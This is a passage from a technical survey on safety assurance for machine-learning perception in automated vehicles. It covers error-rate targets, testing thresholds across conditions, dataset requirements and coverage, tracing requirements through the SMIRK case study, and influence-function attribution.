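Hawkins's derivation starts from a permitted number of misses that someone else has supplied. Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 likewise assumes that engineers using ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 have already turned the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. But ISO 26262 does not deal well with components that have unavoidable errors, and ISO 21448 recommends breaking down the risk in this way without explaining how. This gap matters most when the driver is not watching the road and cannot correct the car's mistakes.

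Their remedy starts from injuries. The team sets an overall limit, for instance that the system must injure fewer people per hour than human drivers do in the same conditions, and gives each dangerous scenario a share of it. For short events, the injury rate in a scenario is

λ × b × c × i

where λ is how often the scenario occurs, *b* is the probability that the system reacts wrongly, *c* is the probability that this leads to a collision, and *i* is the probability that the collision causes an injury of a given severity.

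In one example, a car stopped between two lanes partly blocks the way. This happens once every 50 hours, a wrong reaction always causes a collision, and a tenth of the collisions are fatal. If the scenario's share is one death per billion hours, *b* can be at most 0.0000005, or one wrong reaction in two million encounters. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take about six million encounters without a wrong reaction.

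Werling and colleagues therefore divide the task among three sensors, a camera, a radar and a lidar, and brake when at least two of them detect the obstacle. Suppose the team stages 1,000 encounters on a test track and the sensors miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times. To allow for the limited data, they estimate each sensor's failure rate as

(failures + 1) / (trials + 2)

This gives miss rates of about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the failures are independent, two or more sensors miss the obstacle in about one encounter in 91,000. Testing the complete system would take about 91,000 error-free encounters to reach the same estimate, so testing the sensors separately requires far fewer encounters. The estimated failure rate is still more than 20 times the permitted rate.

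It also depends heavily on the sensors' errors being independent. Werling and colleagues point out that radar and lidar can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object, such as the obstacle in this example, from the background. Measuring each sensor within one scenario removes part of the problem, but other shared causes may remain. Werling and colleagues therefore look for conditions that affect several sensors, such as speed or rain, and include them in a statistical model.

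The model replaces pass or fail with measurable quantities called safety performance variables. One is the distance at which each sensor first locates the obstacle accurately enough. A late detection may still reduce the impact speed, which a count of failures would not show. A computer then simulates many encounters, drawing these quantities at random from distributions that fit the measurements.

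In the example, 100,000 simulated encounters gave a rate of severe or fatal injuries more than seven times the limit for all scenarios combined. A sensitivity analysis, which examines how much each input contributes to the risk, showed that the car's speed mattered most and that more precise braking control would help little. The team therefore limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. Improving the detector is only one way to meet a safety target, and engineers who start from a fixed error rate for the detector might overlook the others.

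The figures in these examples are partly invented for clarity, so they illustrate the method but do not show how safe BMW's car is. The method requires fleet data, accident statistics and a model of the whole vehicle, so a supplier that makes only the detector would have to get its targets from the manufacturer, as ISO/PAS 8800 assumes.

### Whether a target holds at a distance and in rain

A detector that meets its target in one set of conditions may fail in another. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested this for systems that detect cars in lidar data. Each system combined four separately trained networks and estimated its uncertainty in two ways, from how much the networks' estimates of a car's position differed and from their confidence scores for the car's presence. It rejected detections whose uncertainty exceeded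 a threshold. The target limited the share of wrong detections among those it accepted, averaged over frames.

Patel and Jung chose a threshold on data from one condition and applied it unchanged in another. They compared near with far objects, clear weather with rain, and two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own detector. They then used a statistical test to classify each result as evidence that the detector met the target, evidence that it did not, or insufficient to decide. They set limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance as targets, and added looser limits of 5% and 10% to explore how the method behaved.

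Counting every frame as an independent trial made 168 of 240 results conclusive. At the 1% limit, one threshold chosen on nuScenes failed on KITTI in every repetition of the test, each with a different division of the data. Some thresholds also failed when the distance changed. Rain caused failures only at the looser limits. At the 10% limit, moving the threshold from near to far or from clear weather to rain made at least one of the two uncertainty measures fail in four or more of the five repetitions.

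Several thresholds met the 1% limit in the new condition, but they accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. A system that rejected every detection would also meet this limit, because it would make no false ones. Patel and Jung therefore call for a separate target on the share of real cars whose detections reach the software that plans the vehicle's path.

Frames from one recording show the same cars, road and weather, so Patel and Jung repeated the analysis with each recording as a single trial. Only 5 of the 240 results were then conclusive, all successes at the 10% limit. Choosing a threshold for the 1% limit requires at least 299 independent recordings, and testing it requires another 368. Their nuScenes data had 150 recordings, including 24 in daytime rain, and their KITTI data had 45. Counting recordings instead of frames matters as much as the failures themselves, because many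 published tests count frames.

A common measure of how well uncertainty separates right from wrong detections did not reveal that accepted detections were less reliable in rain. It rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones rose from 9% to 17%. The rainy recordings also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not have been the cause. The study covers only cars and one type of network. On nuScenes, its detections matched only 40% of the labelled cars, so the figures do not predict how a finished product would perform, but they do show that a team has to test a target again in each condition.

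### How a target can mislead

Even a correctly measured rate can hide a dangerous weakness. If 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs and a detector misses all of them but only 6% of everyone else, its overall miss rate is 6.9%, within SMIRK's limit of 7%. Similarly, Gauerhof and colleagues found an overall miss rate of 29%, but the rate varied widely with size and visibility.

| Height in the image (pixels) | Fully visible | 25–75% hidden | More than 75% hidden |
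|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 47% | 54% | 62% |
| 75–100 | 20% | 29% | 36% |
| 100–200 | 8% | 16% | 26% |
| 200–400 | 7% | 13% | 19% |
| 400–600 | 11% | 21% | 31% |

The detector missed almost half of the people who appeared smallest in the images, even when they were in full view. These people are usually the farthest away, where the car most needs an early warning. Separate targets for each group would expose such differences, but each group needs enough test images of its own.

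Using the same test data repeatedly also makes results look better than they are. Hawkins's developers train a large number of candidate networks, score them all on the internal test images and choose the one with the best balance of errors. Suppose 20 candidates each have a true detection rate of exactly 95%. Each has about a 4% chance of passing the stricter test described above by missing no more than six of 240 signs. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 58%. Real candidates tend to fail on the same images, so the effect is smaller, but the chosen network's score is still likely to be too high.

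Hawkins deals with this by testing the chosen network on verification data collected by people who did not develop it. Werling and colleagues also recommend restricting the developers' access to this data. If the network fails and the developers adjust it until it passes on the same images, those images are no longer independent of development, and the team needs new ones.

The mix of conditions in the test can differ from the mix on the road. Suppose a detector misses 3% of stop signs in dry weather and 20% in rain. If a tenth of the test images show rain, the overall miss rate is 4.7%, which meets the 95% requirement. In a region where it rains 30% of the time, the same detector misses 8.1%. A detector that meets the requirement separately in dry weather and in rain will meet it for any mixture of the two, if the test images represent each condition well.

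In some conditions, no available detector may meet the limit. Hawkins reports a test with artificial haze in which the chosen network kept its average precision above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. A car that relies on this network needs a way to recognise thicker haze and respond safely. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the component's developers to identify any part of its input range where it fails to meet its safety requirements and report it to the developers of the rest of the vehicle.

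## Writing and checking requirements on the dataset

A detector learns from its training images, and a measured miss rate applies only to the kinds of scene in the test images. A team therefore has to decide what both sets must contain before collecting them, then check the collected images against those requirements. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 sets out what this work must include.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 demands

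Hawkins lists the mandatory points in the standard's clause on data. A project must define a *dataset lifecycle*, a planned series of activities for gathering, analysing, checking and maintaining the data. The plan must allow for revision, because safety requirements change and gaps emerge once cars are in use. The project must also look for *dataset insufficiencies*, shortcomings in the data that could cause a violation of a safety requirement, and find their root causes. The dataset requirements must address these insufficiencies, specify countermeasures and link to the safety requirements they support.

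According to the contents list that DIN publishes, the clause is about 16 pages long, of which about six cover the safety analysis of datasets and only one covers verification.

Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, apply the clause to driving data. They list nine properties that a dataset should have, including accuracy, completeness, representativeness and independence. A team violates independence if it splits neighbouring frames of one video between the training and test sets.

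They also describe four ways to search for insufficiencies, all borrowed from older safety engineering. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, analysts apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the dataset. For a pedestrian detector, "no" might prompt them to ask what happens if the dataset has no pedestrians at night. The guide words can reveal a hazard nobody had considered, but the method takes a lot of work and depends on the experts who take part. Fault tree analysis starts from a known hazard, such as a missed pedestrian, and works back to possible causes in the data.

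### From the operational design domain to a list of features

For the pedestrian detector, the whole procedure could look like this:

1. Define the input space, meaning everything the camera may record within the operational design domain (the conditions in which the car is meant to drive).
2. Choose the features that matter, such as light, weather and distance, and divide each into classes.
3. Give more weight to the classes in which an error is most dangerous.
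4. Write requirements on content and labels, each with a number or condition that somebody can check.
5. Collect the images, and generate those that nobody can photograph safely.
6. Label them according to a written guide, which is part of the specification too.
7. Verify the data against every requirement.
8. Repair the gaps by adding data or by narrowing the conditions in which the car may drive. If a test reveals a feature missing from the list, go back to step 2.

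Hawkins defines the input space semantically, by the scenes a car may encounter, and syntactically, by the images, including their size and resolution. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) derives its list of features from the operational design domain and calls the list exhaustive. But the operational design domain is a description written by people, and the list can be exhaustive only with respect to that description.

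*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an entry in such a description. The team, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, is developing a detector that stops a robot arm when a person is present. Their entry for human movement sets limits of 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 metres per second for arms and legs, and records the assumption that these limits hold for everyone the safety function covers. Because the assumption is written down, a reviewer can object that workers sometimes run.

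Dividing a feature into classes is called *input domain partitioning*, which Salay and Czarnecki take from software testing. Each class should contain inputs that the component is meant to handle similarly. Some features, such as the hour of the day, have no natural boundaries, so the team has to choose and justify them.

Salay and Czarnecki also want coverage to depend on risk, with more examples of high-risk inputs to lower the error rate on them. They give no formula, but one simple scheme weights each situation by how often it occurs times how much harm an error would do. If an error would do 20 times as much harm in 1% of encounters as in the rest, those encounters get a weight of 0.01 × 20 = 0.20, against 0.99 for the others, and make up about 17% of the dataset.

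### Five requirements for road sign images

Hawkins derives five data requirements for his road sign detector and groups them under four criteria. Relevance is how well the data matches the car and its surroundings, accuracy concerns the labels, balance concerns the number of examples of each class, and completeness is whether all the listed conditions appear.

| Criterion | Requirement | How the team checked or repaired the data |
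|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images represent those from the car's own camera | Compared the two cameras' performance and resolution |
| Relevance | All signs are ones found on UK roads | Removed images with other signs |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained the annotators and inspected a random sample |
| Balance | Equal numbers of every sign in the UK regulations | Merged rare classes and discarded surplus speed limit signs |
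| Completeness | Every viable combination of six listed features appears | Counted the features and added synthetic images |

The team used about 52,000 images from German roads for a car that will drive in the UK. The images came from a different camera than the car's, which the team accepted because it had comparable performance and the same resolution. Hawkins says the relevance requirement also covers the camera's position on the vehicle, but he does not mention this when he describes the check.

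Removing German signs that do not apply in the UK does not add the British signs that Germany lacks. The remaining images also still show German surroundings. Germans drive on the right, so roadside signs usually appear on the right of the image, whereas in the UK they usually appear on the left. Mirroring the images would move the signs but also reverse their words and arrows. The requirement covers only the signs, so a dataset can meet it without containing any images of British roads.

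The accuracy requirement also has a gap, because a box around the entire image contains the whole sign and therefore complies. The team needs to set an upper limit on the size of the box, since the car has to locate signs to within 1.2 metres. Random inspection works well once the requirement is right. If 299 randomly chosen boxes contain no errors, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the boxes are wrong.

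To balance the classes, the team merged the warning signs for different kinds of wildlife. The detector can then no longer tell these signs apart. This is harmless if the car reacts to all of them in the same way, but whoever designs the car's reactions has to agree to it. Merging also does not satisfy the requirement as written, which asks for equal numbers of every sign, because the UK regulations define far more classes than the 43 in the dataset.

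Hawkins presents the example as a single pass through a process that a real project would repeat many times. Reviewers should find gaps like these on a second pass, and they can do so without training a network because the requirements are written down.

### Counting the combinations

The completeness requirement refers to the six features over which the detector must keep its average precision of at least 0.90.

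| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

These levels give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Hawkins wants the features represented for every class of sign, so the 43 classes make 74,304 cells. The 52,000 images average 0.7 per cell. The internal test set, a fifth of the images, would fill at most one cell in seven. Real images are also unevenly distributed, because most driving is in ordinary weather past undamaged signs, so a large majority of the cells would be empty.

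The requirement covers only *viable* combinations, but Hawkins does not list them. If the team decides that there is no glare in the dark, it removes 432 of the 1,728 combinations. That leaves 55,728 cells, still more than the number of images. The exclusion is also doubtful, since oncoming headlights can dazzle a camera at night. Each exclusion is a claim about the world, so the team should record it with a reason.

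The only shortage Hawkins reports was of images with heavy rain, and the team added synthetic ones to fill it. It used simple mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add rain and glare, then inspected random samples of the results.

*Exploiting CLIP Self Consistency to Automate Image Augmentation for Safety Critical* (Gannamaneni, 2024) supports altering real photographs. Simulating whole scenes requires costly maps and digital objects, and the images still lack realism. An altered photograph stays closer to real data. But a program that adds rain by drawing streaks on a photograph of a dry street may leave out the wet road, the spray from other vehicles and the drops on the lens.

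Hawkins's team also used altered images in the verification data where it could not get real ones. If the same program adds rain to both the training and verification images, a good score may only show that the network can handle that program's rain. With even a few hundred photographs of real rain, kept out of training, the team could compare miss rates in real and synthetic rain. A large difference would mean that the synthetic images cannot stand in for real ones.

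### Covering pairs of conditions

A less demanding rule is *pairwise coverage*, which requires every pair of levels from two different features to appear together at least once. An image of a half-hidden sign in heavy rain at night covers three pairs: heavy rain with night, heavy rain with a half-hidden sign, and night with a half-hidden sign. The six features and the class of sign give 1,086 pairs, which 172 well-chosen images can cover. This is the minimum, because each of the 43 classes has to appear with each of the four levels of rain.

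Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues tried this approach at Bosch in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*. Their scene shows a child crossing the road at a junction in front of a car. Ten features, including the time of day, the road surface and the contrast between the child and the background, gave 11,520 combinations. After they excluded impossible combinations, such as a wet road without reflections, a program covered all 321 remaining pairs of feature values with 21 test cases. Covering every set of three values took 73 test cases.

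In an experiment with random selection, 21 cases missed about 28 pairs on average, and 50 missed about three. A set of 100 cases usually covered every pair. The experiment favored random selection because it drew every level of a feature equally often. On real roads, snow at night may be so rare that months of recorded driving would not include it.

The same method can find gaps in an existing dataset. Gladisch and colleagues analysed Cityscapes, the collection of street images on which CityPersons is based. Because the dataset lacked detailed records of the conditions, they instead used the presence or absence of 34 labelled classes, such as "person" or "bridge". The training images covered 89.8% of the pairs and the validation images 82.9%. Some of the missing pairs do not matter because they involve labels that never vary, such as the one for the recording car itself. But the validation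 images also contained no tunnels, so testing on them could not reveal a weakness there.

Pairwise coverage can miss dangerous combinations of three or more conditions. Only four of the 172 road sign images have to show a stop sign, so the set's only half-hidden sign in thick fog might be a speed limit sign. Hawkins's team asked experts which combinations are difficult for human drivers or earlier automated systems, and added images of them to the verification data. One was a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, which for a stop sign is a combination of four levels that pairwise coverage does not require.

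The evidence for testing small combinations of factors comes from ordinary software. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, one or two factors cause most software failures, and nearly all failures involve six or fewer. NIST still warns against testing only pairs of factors. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) reports that testing combinations of two to four factors can find more than 90% of failures, and recommends such tests for neural networks.

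That figure may not apply to neural networks, because a detector may find one half-hidden sign in fog and miss the next. One image per pair is enough to show that the team has included every pair, but far too few to train a network or measure an error rate. Gladisch and colleagues also note that training in particular may need many images for each combination.

A team can also use expert knowledge to limit the number of combinations, as in *k-projection coverage*, which *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes. For road signs, experts might require every combination of fog, darkness and hiding (36 for each class) and accept pairs for everything else.

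### Rare cases in training and testing

Training reduces the average error over all the images, so a rare situation has little influence on the result. If one training image in 1,000 shows a person stepping out from behind a parked van at night, a network can fail to detect all such people and barely change the average error. Including more of these images, or giving each one more weight, increases the effect of these failures on the average.

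Training on equal numbers of each class can make a network overestimate the probability of rare classes. Suppose a blurred sign looks equally like a speed limit and a wildlife warning. A network trained on equal numbers of both should give each a probability of 50%, but if speed limits are 19 times as common on the road, the correct probabilities are 95% and 5%. The network will therefore report too many wildlife warnings unless the team corrects its confidence scores for the real frequencies. The same effect can increase false alarms in a pedestrian detector.

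Test data has another purpose, which is to estimate how often the detector will fail on the road. For that estimate, the mix of situations in the data must match the mix on the road, or the team must correct for the difference. In a hypothetical example, the team tests 1,000 ordinary encounters with pedestrians and 1,000 in which the person steps out from behind a vehicle at night.

| Encounter | Share on the road | Tested | Missed | Miss rate |
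|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| From behind a vehicle at night | 1% | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

The detector missed 340 of 2,000 people, or 17%, but this is not its miss rate on the road. Weighting each group by its share on the road gives

0.99 × 4% + 0.01 × 30% = 4.26%

If the team had instead taken 2,000 encounters at random from the road, only about 20 would have been of the dangerous kind. Six misses among those 20 would be compatible with a true miss rate from 12% to 54%. With 1,000 dangerous encounters, the range is about 27% to 33%, but the overall estimate is slightly less precise, with a margin of about 1.2 percentage points instead of 0.9.

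The correction works only if the team knows how common each group is, which it has to learn from recordings of normal driving. The images within each group must also be typical of that group. If the night-time encounters all come from one street, no weighting will make them represent other streets.

Hawkins says verification data should not be balanced in the way development data is. His team's verification set contained extra images at the extremes of each feature and of combinations the experts considered difficult, so a single score on that set does not estimate performance on the road. The team should report results for each condition and weight them before claiming an overall rate.

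### Requirements that count images

Abbaspour and colleagues give three example requirements and show how to test a dataset against them. The first is that the real-world test set must contain at least 2,200 frames. The second is that there must be at least 10,000 fully annotated training and validation images for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. The third is that annotated pedestrians must have no more than 70% of the body hidden.

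Abbaspour and colleagues apply ordinary software testing methods to the data. For the size requirement, they divide possible datasets into classes that should pass or fail. A set of 11,000 fully annotated images passes, and a set of 9,000 fails. A set of 11,000 with only 9,500 annotated also fails, and in their worked example this failure reveals that 1,500 images bypassed the annotation process. For the limit on how much of a pedestrian may be hidden, they test values around the boundary. Pedestrians 69.9% or 70.0% hidden pass, and those 70.1% hidden fail.

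A program can easily run checks like these whenever the dataset changes, and they would catch a real error such as the 1,500 images without labels. But 10,000 fully annotated images of an empty motorway would pass them. Abbaspour and colleagues have reviewers confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the operational design domain, but they do not show the calculation.

The 70% limit is more worrying. Annotators have to guess the outline of a body's hidden part, so they cannot tell 70.0% from 70.1%. More importantly, the limit keeps people who are mostly hidden out of the data. Gauerhof and colleagues' detector missed these people most often at every size, but nobody would have measured this under the 70% rule. A better requirement would set a minimum number of pedestrians at each level of occlusion, with a separate rule for those whom even an annotator can barely see.

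The number of images should follow from the safety requirement, so that an assessor can check the reason for it. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a hands-free driving system. Its software for recognising suitable roads must be at least 99% accurate, and its accuracy must differ by no more than two percentage points between settings such as wet and dry roads. To measure that difference to within one percentage point, a team needs about 760 independent images from each setting.

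The last hazard in the worked case is one that counting the data would not reveal. Engineers know from experience that vision systems can mistake shadows for obstacles and that strong light contrast can hide a pedestrian. Abbaspour and colleagues propose creating such scenes with a simulator or a generative model and adding them to the test data. They do not report how a detector performed on these scenes.

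They also examined the published descriptions of well-known driving datasets for evidence of the nine properties. KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset all document how their sensors were calibrated and how to reproduce a test. The evidence for completeness and representativeness was only partial, and the evidence for independence was partial for KITTI and absent for the other two. Independence matters because, as Abbaspour and colleagues report, another study found that the same places appear in the training and test data of nuScenes. When the researchers separated the places, the scores of systems that draw road maps from sensor data fell significantly.

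### A person detector in a factory

Kurzidem and colleagues at Fraunhofer had to build their own dataset, so they mounted three cameras on the ceiling of a laboratory that imitates a production hall. The detector must stop the robot arm for people but not for the automated vehicles that carry goods. The team searched for situations in which existing detectors perform poorly, recorded more of them and updated their description of the operating conditions whenever they found a new difficulty.

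The resulting test set has 2,520 frames with 7,532 labelled people, of whom the detector missed 1,897 (25%). Kurzidem and colleagues sorted the critical situations into three groups: people who were partly hidden, for example by a box they were carrying; people in unusual poses, such as bending down to tie a shoe; and people who looked unusual, such as those in fire protection suits. Public datasets mostly show people standing or walking in ordinary clothes, so a network trained on them has seen few such cases.

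Kurzidem and colleagues chose these scenes because they were difficult, so the 25% miss rate does not estimate the rate in a normal shift. They nevertheless used it to check their safety target of fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. They calculated that 0.2518⁹ is below 10⁻⁵, so nine consecutive frames would be enough if errors in different frames were independent. They acknowledge that this assumption excludes systematic errors, but their own examples are systematic. A worker who crouches for several seconds looks much the same in all nine frames.

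The calculation also compares a probability per nine frames with a limit per hour. At 10 frames per second, an hour contains 4,000 groups of nine frames. Even if errors were independent, the detector would miss a person in all nine frames of a group about once in every 61 hours that the person was in view. Most such misses would cause no harm, because the arm would also have to be about to hit the person, but the target allows only one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

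To detect people in unusual poses, the team chose a conventional motion-detection program, although it also mentions adding more varied images. Because the program does not depend on the training data, it can detect a crouching worker whom the network misses, but only if the worker is moving. The team relies on the other two cameras to detect hidden people.

### Finding features that nobody listed

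A coverage figure measures only how well the data covers the features on a list, so it cannot reveal a feature missing from that list, such as wheelchairs. Salay and Czarnecki use the term *unknown unknowns* for cases whose labels do not follow from the labels of known examples. Adding more images of the listed conditions does little to reveal such cases, so the team needs a source of ideas outside its list.

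Checklists from other projects are a good place to start. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger at the Austrian Institute of Technology developed CV-HAZOP, which applies the guide-word method to computer vision in general. The checklist has more than 1,000 entries, according to *test data for dependable computer vision applications*, and each describes something in a scene or camera that may cause an error. A team can decide which entries apply to its car and look for matching images. The checklist covers only the hazards its developers thought of, but because they were not thinking about this team's product, they may have included some that the team would miss.

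Salay and Czarnecki suggest using computers to search as well. Rare-event simulation concentrates on unlikely parts of the input space. Generative networks can produce images close to the boundary between "pedestrian" and "not a pedestrian", where a detector is most likely to make mistakes. Both methods are limited to inputs that the simulator or generator can produce.

Recordings from the road can reveal situations that everyone has overlooked. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) compares them with the training data by defining a measure of the share of combinations seen in operation that are missing from training. If the recordings contain 150 different pairs of conditions and 12 of them never occur in training, the share is 8%. The measure finds new combinations of listed features, but a person still has to notice a feature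 that isn't on the list.

People who review recordings can estimate how often new kinds of encounter will still appear. Suppose they log 10,000 independent encounters with pedestrians and sort them into kinds, and 30 kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, gives a chance of 30 / 10,000, or 0.3%, that the next encounter will be of a new kind. A car that has 100 such encounters a day would then have one of a new kind about every three days. The estimate holds only for the roads in the recordings, and it depends on how finely the reviewers distinguish kinds.

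Teams can add a newly discovered feature without rebuilding the dataset. Gladisch and colleagues had 420 test cases covering all pairs of 15 road and lane features when they added a sixteenth, how slippery the road is. If all the earlier cases had normal grip, 63 new ones were enough. If grip had varied at random, the existing cases usually covered the new pairs. Teams therefore benefit from collecting varied data even before they know which variations matter, as long as they can later determine the conditions in each image.

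Some features will still be unlisted when the car goes on sale. Salay and Czarnecki recommend that the team argue that cases relevant to safety are very likely to be in the data already or to follow from it. They also recommend novelty detection, in which a program compares each camera image with the training data and triggers a fallback if the image is too different. This can work for an unfamiliar kind of weather, which changes the whole image. It is less reliable for a wheelchair user on an ordinary street, because almost everything in that image is familiar.

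## Tracing learned behaviour back to hazards

When a car fails to brake in a situation that nobody listed, its developers have to work back from the failure to the cause. In ordinary software they can follow the trace links between hazards, requirements, code and tests, but a learned component has only some of those links.

### What the links do for a program

Engineers follow trace links in both directions. Going forward, they start from a requirement and look for the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For example, SMIRK's time-to-collision program must raise an alert when the time to collision falls below four seconds. Following the links reveals a missing function if no code makes this comparison, or an untested one if no test runs that code.

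To trace backward, engineers start from a piece of code and look for the requirement that justifies it. Suppose the program also has a line that suppresses alerts below 10 km/h, which a developer added to stop false alarms in a car park. No requirement mentions this, so the line is an unintended function. The team must either delete it or write the missing requirement and check that requirement against the hazard analysis.

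The links also make changes easier. If the threshold rises from four seconds to five, engineers can follow the links to the line they have to change and the tests they have to repeat.

### Where the links break

SMIRK's pedestrian detector has about 7.5 million adjustable values in 191 layers, and no single value implements a requirement. The network uses nearly all of them both to detect a child 40 metres away and to ignore a traffic cone, so an engineer cannot trace either requirement to a specific part of it.

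Tracing backward from learned behaviour also fails. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that one test case can achieve 100% structural coverage of a neural network, so a reviewer can't detect an unintended function by looking for unvisited branches.

Even if researchers link part of a network to a function, retraining can break the link. Suppose they find a neuron that responds to legs in a layer of 100 neurons of the same type. Swapping any two of these neurons, with all their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so the layer has 100! equivalent arrangements (a 158-digit number). After retraining from different starting weights, the leg detector may be anywhere in the layer, or several neurons may detect legs jointly. Adding a few hundred images to the training data can change every weight, so researchers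 have to repeat all their tests after retraining.

### A chain of documents, data and measurements

Developers can still connect a hazard to a test result, but they have to do so through the data and the training process, and the links along the way show different things.

| Link | Kind | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard to safety requirement | Logical | An argument that meeting the requirement keeps the hazard acceptably unlikely |
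| Safety requirement to dataset requirement | Logical, but incomplete | Reasons why training or testing needs certain images |
| Dataset requirement to data | Logical if a program checks every image, statistical if people check a sample | Counts and label inspections |
| Data to training run | Record | Dataset version, settings and random seed |
| Training run to model version | Record | The file of weights and its identifier |
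| Model version to test result | Statistical | Error rates on independent images |

If a team discovers that one batch of images has bad labels, it can use the two records to identify every network that learned from the batch and every car that runs one of those networks. But even accurate records don't explain a network's behaviour, so the team cannot tell from them whether the bad labels caused a particular accident.

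ISO/PAS 8800 requires teams to link dataset requirements to the AI safety requirements they support. An assessor can then see why a dataset must contain children at 50 metres, or discover a safety requirement that no data supports. When the hazard analysis changes, the team also knows which data to reconsider. Abbaspour and colleagues write that surveys of driving datasets often don't demonstrate such tracing concretely, and they propose extending it to measurable properties of the dataset and the evidence for them.

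However, this link does not show that a network trained on compliant data will meet the safety requirement. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same data, so every copy had the same link to it, but pairs of them disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs.

### One requirement through SMIRK

Borg and colleagues published SMIRK's code, its 185 gigabytes of data and its safety case, so outsiders can trace a requirement from end to end. The safety case contains 34 items of evidence and follows AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning. The table traces the limit on missed pedestrians.

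| Step | Content in SMIRK |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The system misses a pedestrian and does not brake |
| System safety requirement | Brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Requirement on the recognition software | Identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the time to collision is below four seconds |
| Performance target | Miss no more than 7% within 50 metres |
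| Dataset requirement | Include all types of pedestrian found in the operational design domain |
| Data | Eight pedestrian figures in 616 scenarios each, with three figures in the development data |
| Training run | Ten passes through the training images, starting without pretrained weights |
| Model version | A 14-megabyte file, with a confidence threshold of 0.448 |
| Test result | 165 misses in 92,592 verification images (0.18%) |

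The detector easily met this target but missed another, which allowed false detections within 80 metres in at most 0.1% of images. The rate on the internal test data was 0.42%. Most of the false detections were cones and spheres, and the only simple geometric shape in the development data was a cylinder.

SMIRK has a second network for this problem, an anomaly detector. It compresses the picture of an object into 1,024 numbers and tries to reconstruct the picture from them. The reconstruction tends to be worse for objects unlike those in the training data, so the software rejects an object when the error exceeds a threshold. On the verification data, this cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, or 0.015% of images.

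The anomaly detector also rejected people. Misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927, or 3.2% of the images, which is still below the 7% limit. But the published breakdown shows that 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were of the construction worker, the only adult man in the verification data. Every figure appears in the same scenarios, so he should account for about 30,700 of the images at that range. His miss rate there was therefore about 8%, which is above the limit when he is considered alone. Borg and colleagues described children as the most troublesome group and showed that the detector met its targets for them, but they reported no such check for the worker.

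The trace suggests how this happened. The dataset as a whole meets its requirement to include all types of pedestrian, and that requirement is linked to the performance target. But the construction worker appears only in the verification data, so the anomaly detector was trained without images of anyone dressed like him, even though the car was supposed to recognise such people.

Another link connects a requirement to a less strict test. In 99% of five-image sequences, the software must not miss a pedestrian more than once. This allows 1% of sequences to fail, but the test accepted up to 3%. With the anomaly detector running, 2.3% failed, so SMIRK passed the test but violated the requirement as written. The misses were also clustered. If they had been scattered at random, only about 0.4% of sequences would have contained two or more.

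The team recorded its links in a matrix of 12 requirements on the recognition software and 19 on the dataset. The text lists a twentieth dataset requirement, to include both positive and negative examples, which has no column in the matrix. Borg and colleagues say they included this requirement mainly to match earlier work and to anticipate assessors' questions. Tracing should expose requirements without links, and this one is directly relevant to ghost braking.

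Finally, the team tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK began braking at the first possible moment in all of them, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and it hit her at almost its original speed of 16 metres per second. Both scenarios count as passes because the safety requirement is to start braking. Tracing the requirement back to the hazard shows that meeting it does not always prevent the injury.

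All of this happened in a simulator, on a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who was always upright. The simulator supplied exact labels, so the link from dataset requirements to data was much stronger than it would be with human annotators. The project also largely removed the records linking contributions to individual partners, because the industrial partners worried about liability.

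### Training-data attribution

The records list all the images used to train SMIRK's network, but not which ones were responsible for a particular output. *Training-data attribution* aims to estimate each image's influence on an output, which is how much the output would change if developers retrained the network without that image. Measuring this directly would take one training run per image, or roughly 110,000 runs for SMIRK.

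Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. If developers remove a training example *z* from a set of *n*, the loss on a test image *t* changes by approximately

(1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is how the loss on *z* responds to a small change in each weight, and ∇L(t) is the equivalent for the test image *t*. H describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. The result is large and positive if learning from *z* also helped with *t*, and negative if it made *t* harder. Koh and Liang used the method to find mislabelled examples.

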